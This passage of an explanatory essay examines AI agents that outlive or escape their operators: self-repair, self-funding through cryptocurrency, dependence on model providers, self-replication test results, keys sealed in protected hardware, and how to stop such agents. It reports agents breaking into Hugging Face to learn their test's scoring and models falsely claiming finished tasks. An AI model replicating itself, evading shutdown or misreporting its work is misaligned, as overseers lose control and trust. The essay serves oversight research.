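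Zittrain's precedents include the Morris worm, which spread much further across the internet in 1988 than its author intended, and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He also described two Amazon booksellers whose programs apparently set prices based on each other's. One charged about 1 percent less than its rival and the other about 30 percent more, so each round raised both prices by almost 29 percent (0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287). At one round a day, a $20 book would pass $2.4 million, roughly the price a shopper noticed, in 47 days.

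None of these programs is known to have lost its operator. Like the failures at Knight and Quoine, they are evidence that damage can build up while nobody is watching, but they don't show how long an abandoned program lasts. Zittrain's comparison with space junk is closer, because nobody takes responsibility for the junk and collisions produce more of it. Unlike the tide job, worms can also multiply, and so could agents that start other agents.

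He proposed that AI agents should owe their users the kind of loyalty a financial adviser owes a client. This would do little about abandoned agents. A human agent's authority usually ends when the client dies, but a program would need some way to detect the death.

He also suggested a step limit, modeled on how the internet discards lost data. Each packet of data carries a counter that every router lowers by one when forwarding it, and the router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet. An agent would likewise stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted it. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that takes 50 steps a day would stop after 20 days, while one that takes one step a day would run for almost three years. Busy agents would stop first, which seems right because they can usually do more damage. But the limit works for packets because other people's routers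 enforce it. Someone running an agent on their own machine could reset the counter, so a model provider or another outside company would have to keep count.

Zittrain also proposed a label, like a car's license plate, that identifies an agent and gives a way to reach the person behind it. Operators who used the label could have their legal liability capped in return. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, similarly notes that regulators need to identify an agent's users to hold them accountable. Wikipedia's editors might have learned from a label who ran TomWikiAssist, but it wouldn't have helped them with Yapperbot, whose operator was known but never answered. When the operator is gone, it is more useful to be able to undo the agent's actions, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls a rollback.

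### Agents that repair themselves

If the social network changed its interface, an agent doing the tide job could read the new instructions, rewrite its own code and carry on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair cycle in which the agent monitors its results, proposes a change, tests it, puts it into use and returns to the old version if results get worse.

Self-repair removes only some of the usual causes of failure. With the invented rates in the survival formula, 5 percent of programs were still running after three years. If an agent could get around nine in ten closures of hosts and interfaces, its chance of lasting that long would rise only to about 9 percent, because payments and credentials would still fail. If it could also replace nine in ten expired credentials, its chance would be about 33 percent. An agent with access to its owner's email might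 manage that, since many services send password resets there.

Repairs also bring a risk that the tide job doesn't have. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent's changes to its own memory or instructions can break things that used to work, and that small early mistakes can build up over a long task. Suppose an agent makes one repair a month, and each has a 2 percent chance of breaking something it can't fix. The agent has a 78 percent chance of avoiding such a failure for one year and a 30 percent chance of avoiding it for five.

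Those odds should improve as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which are more like repairing a broken script than running a business for years.

An agent can also keep working while its behaviour gradually changes. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this through speculative design, which uses an imagined future to expose problems early. After the owner's death, the model behind the agent may change, the agent's memory fills up with whatever it has encountered, and nobody corrects the result. Old programs can become harmful too, as Power Peg did when Knight changed the code around it, but Power Peg couldn't rewrite itself.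 Anyone who finds an abandoned agent should therefore check what it has done recently, because its original instructions may no longer describe its behaviour.

### What an agent costs to run

A simple bot costs about as much as the machine it runs on, but an agent also has the cost of its model. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model from early 2026. The table combines that figure with the $4-a-month machine from the booking website example and invented figures for minutes of model use.

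| Program | Model use per month | Model cost | Total with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide job | None | $0 | $4 |
| Agent that posts tide times, one minute a day | 30 minutes | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Agent that checks a list every half hour, 30 seconds each time | 12 hours | $12 | $16 |
| Agent that works nonstop | 730 hours | $730 | $734 |

The totals are rough, because other models can cost far more and prices have been falling. An agent that works nonstop costs more than 180 times as much as the tide job, but an agent that does the tide job's work costs hardly any more than the tide job itself.

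The $500 in Zittrain's harassment example would pay for the nonstop agent for about three weeks, the half-hourly one for more than two and a half years, and a simple bot for over ten. So running costs tightly limit how long a forgotten agent can run only if it is busy. A large bill also makes the agent easier to notice. A small firm would probably question $734 a month, though a large company might not. An agent can also write an ordinary script and leave it running without a model, as Ash did, which costs only as much as a simple bot.

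### Agents that earn their own money

A worm runs on computers its victims pay for, and a smart contract's callers pay for its computation. An AI agent could instead try to earn the money it needs to keep running. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for one that can cover its own costs, move or copy itself between machines, and adapt to change, all without a person's help.

They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything. An agent reaches the second when its expected income, E[R], covers its costs over some period:

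E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for model calls, outside tools, rented machines, payment fees and failed attempts. At the third level the agent can also copy itself to new machines, and at the fourth it can revise its own methods and code as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. The nonstop agent in the table costs about $169 a week, so it would make a profit of about $31 on that income. But even an agent that covers its costs on average needs enough cash to last between payments. If the nonstop agent started with $300 and received $800 at the end of each month, it would run out of money after 12 days.

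Most documented attempts have depended on cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, agents issue their own tokens and create successors. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent "dies" if the total value of its tokens falls below a set level, and its remaining money goes back to its parent. Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most have only one source of income, usually novelty tokens. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a survey of more than 1,900 projects, which found no clear evidence for most AI-agent crypto platforms that their agents traded on their own.

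Agents looking for ordinary work have had little success. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents on a platform called iLands sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks. The agents offered articles and other services, and some pleaded that they needed the money to keep running. One agent, Yun, was trying to earn its first $20 but had received no orders in 26 days. Bronsdon (2026) did buy a piece of writing from an iLands agent, as described in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*. At $1 an hour, $8 would cover one working day. Yun's budget was internal to iLands, so the company presumably decides whether an agent that runs out of money actually stops.

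Another agent, Tally, received $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Its website, Running Unattended, showed no income on the second day, which was too early to prove much. Stronger evidence comes from another AI-run business that Tally found, whose site still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Tally also relied on a human to set up the accounts that an AI can't legally open.

A person was still involved in Automaton, an open-source agent whose creator, Sigil, promised that it needed no human operator. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* examines the agent, which is supposed to earn money for its own computing and copy itself. Sigil wrote "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", but also mentioned buying more servers for Conway Cloud, apparently the project's own hosting service.

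Payment totals don't show whether AI agents are supporting themselves. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, has counted 198.9 million transactions since May 2025 through x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services. The payments totaled about $52.7 million and averaged about 26 cents. Some came from ordinary automation, and an agent that pays through x402 may be spending its owner's money.

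Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They argue that an agent needn't be good at every kind of work, since it could survive on one profitable niche or by working only when work pays. This is plausible, especially for an agent as cheap as the half-hourly one, which would need only $16 a month.

A cryptocurrency wallet would remove one common reason abandoned programs stop running, which is that their bills go unpaid. A bank closes a dead customer's account, but anyone or any program with a wallet's key can keep spending from it. Some companies that sell access to models already accept cryptocurrency. However, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the companies behind the two main digital dollars can freeze them and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. No company can freeze ether in this way.

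Hu and Fangting write that a blockchain agent can't die but "can only go bankrupt", because anyone could pay to revive it decades later. That is true of its wallet, but if its program and memory are on a rented server, the hosting company will usually delete them within months of the last payment. After that, no one could revive the agent unless someone had kept a copy.

### Dependence on a model provider

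An agent that uses a company's hosted model can stop working even when its bills are paid. *On the homelessness of artificial intelligence*, a forum essay, describes agents that disappear because someone didn't renew a subscription or a product manager changed direction. Companies also retire old models, and an absent operator won't see the notice.

Suppose a provider announces that it will retire a model in two months. A living customer would switch her agent to another model by changing one line in its settings. If she has died and that line specifies an exact version, every call to the model fails once it is retired. If the line specifies the provider's latest model, the calls go to the successor and the agent keeps running, perhaps behaving differently. An agent that reads her email and can edit its own settings might see the notice and make the change itself.

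OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could together stop most of the products in the AI Agent Index. No three companies ever had that much power over ordinary bots. A provider can also cut off a single customer, but it normally has no reason to suspect that a customer is dead while the payments continue.

Open-weight models have no such end point. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with a suitable machine can download and run the model. The developer can't switch off these copies. It also can't repair them because it no longer hosts the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

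An operator doesn't have to give up much ability to get this independence. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a machine that can run a large model costs much more than $4 a month, so an agent with its own model is more likely to run out of money, even though its model can't be retired.

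### Whether agents can copy themselves

Worms outlast their operators by copying themselves, and AISI has tested how close AI agents are to doing the same. In 2025, its *RepliBench* divided self-replication into four stages and tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of many outside services.

| Stage | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Getting money and computing power | Strong at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency. Some success at persuading simulated people to give money. Complete failure on identity checks |
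| Getting a copy of the model's weights | Difficulty with more realistic defences |
| Starting a copy on another machine | Difficulty, especially when building a reliable setup from scratch |
| Keeping access to that machine | Difficulty |

The best model scored over 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine in their hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7 percent chance on each attempt would score about 52 percent. Such a low success rate per attempt may be enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure alerts someone.

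AISI's December 2025 report followed 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One reason for caution is that an agent has to complete every stage. If it had an independent 60 percent chance at each of the four stages, it would complete all of them only 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it would succeed 66 percent of the time.

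By late October 2026 AISI had listed no newer RepliBench results, but other evidence suggests its assessment is out of date. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit, measured an 81 percent success rate for self-replication against weakly protected targets. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later were trying to learn how their test was scored, so the break-in is evidence that agents can get into other people's machines, but not that they can survive on them.

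According to Qu and colleagues, a family of copies lasts if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). The same condition applies to a worm, but an honest agent also has to pay for each new machine. Saving $31 a week, the blogging agent would need about 24 weeks to cover a month's running costs for one copy. Its family would shrink unless each copy lasted longer than that on average. An agent that broke into machines could avoid the expense, but their owners would then have a reason to remove it.

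Copies of an agent also have a weakness that PlugX lacked. If they call a hosted model, each copy can be small, but the provider can stop them all by closing their shared account. No provider can stop copies that carry their own open-weight model, but each one needs a large download and a powerful machine, whereas PlugX could fit on a USB drive and run on almost any Windows computer.

### What protected hardware changes

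A smart contract has no off switch because thousands of computers run it. A large language model needs far too much computing power for each of those computers to run it. An agent's model therefore normally runs on a particular machine or at a particular company, and whoever controls that hardware can turn the model off.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose rules are stored on the Solana blockchain. On 2 August 2026 its operator permanently gave up the power to change those rules, much as Tornado Cash's developers had done, so nobody can now rewrite them. But the operator can still stop the agent by turning off an ordinary program that supplies it with proofs, or by withholding a signature that it needs in every cycle. The agent also stops if Solana stops or its wallet runs out of funds.

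With protected hardware, the person who launched an agent can also lose control of its payments. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this hardware as an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operating system can't read. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can create its cryptocurrency key inside this area, so nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can copy the key or sign payments in its place.

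The machine's owner can still stop the agent by switching off the machine. Police who seize an ordinary server can usually stop the agent, read its files and recover any stolen money. If the agent's key is in protected hardware that works as intended, they can stop the agent but may never recover the money. An heir who wanted to correct the agent's instructions might also only be able to leave it running or switch it off.

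Switching off one machine isn't enough if other hosts will run the agent. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would shut down an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene. Hu and Fangting suggest a quarantine, in which websites stop listing the agent, issuers freeze its digital dollars and data services refuse its requests. The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked similarly and left the pools running. A quarantine should harm an agent more, because an agent has to keep buying computing, while the pools can sit unused for years at no cost.

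Hu and Fangting also invented a fictional rule, dated 2035, that would require every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for ways to defeat it. Someone could fake the owner's death, or murder the owner, to inherit the agent. An agent could also hire people to pose as its owner and heir. Each fix required another check on who was dead or who was human, and they left the last problem unsolved. Any real system that passes agents to heirs would also need reliable proof of death.

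### Asking an agent to stop

Someone who finds an AI agent can ask it what it is doing and who set it up, which is impossible with the tide job, and may be able to stop it with a single message. When an editor asked TomWikiAssist about its purpose, it named its supposed operator, whereas Microsoft's staff needed a "scream test" to find out who used a server.

But the agent's answer may be wrong. In RepliBench, some models reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing. People make mistakes about their machines too, so asking the agent is still worthwhile if someone checks its answer against the machine's records. The records may also show programs that the agent started and no longer controls, such as Ash's scripts.

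An agent's silence is hard to interpret because, according to Tally's log, a dead session can't report that it is dead. An operator can ask for a daily message confirming that the agent is working, but this helps only if somebody notices when the message doesn't arrive.

The agent also needs a rule about whom to obey. If it obeys everyone, a stranger can take it over, as the impostor did with Ash. If it obeys only its owner, it will ignore everyone's requests to stop after the owner dies. Smart contract developers face a similar choice when they decide who holds an admin key. An operator could let a wider group stop the agent but keep for itself the right to give it new instructions. The red button on Geiger's Wikipedia bot worked this way. If someone mistakenly stopped an agent that runs a tide account, followers might miss a few days of posts, whereas a stranger who could give the agent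 orders could post anything in its owner's name.

A stop message works only if the agent complies, so whoever finds an abandoned agent still needs to identify the accounts and machines it uses, so that its credentials can be revoked or its machine switched off without its cooperation.
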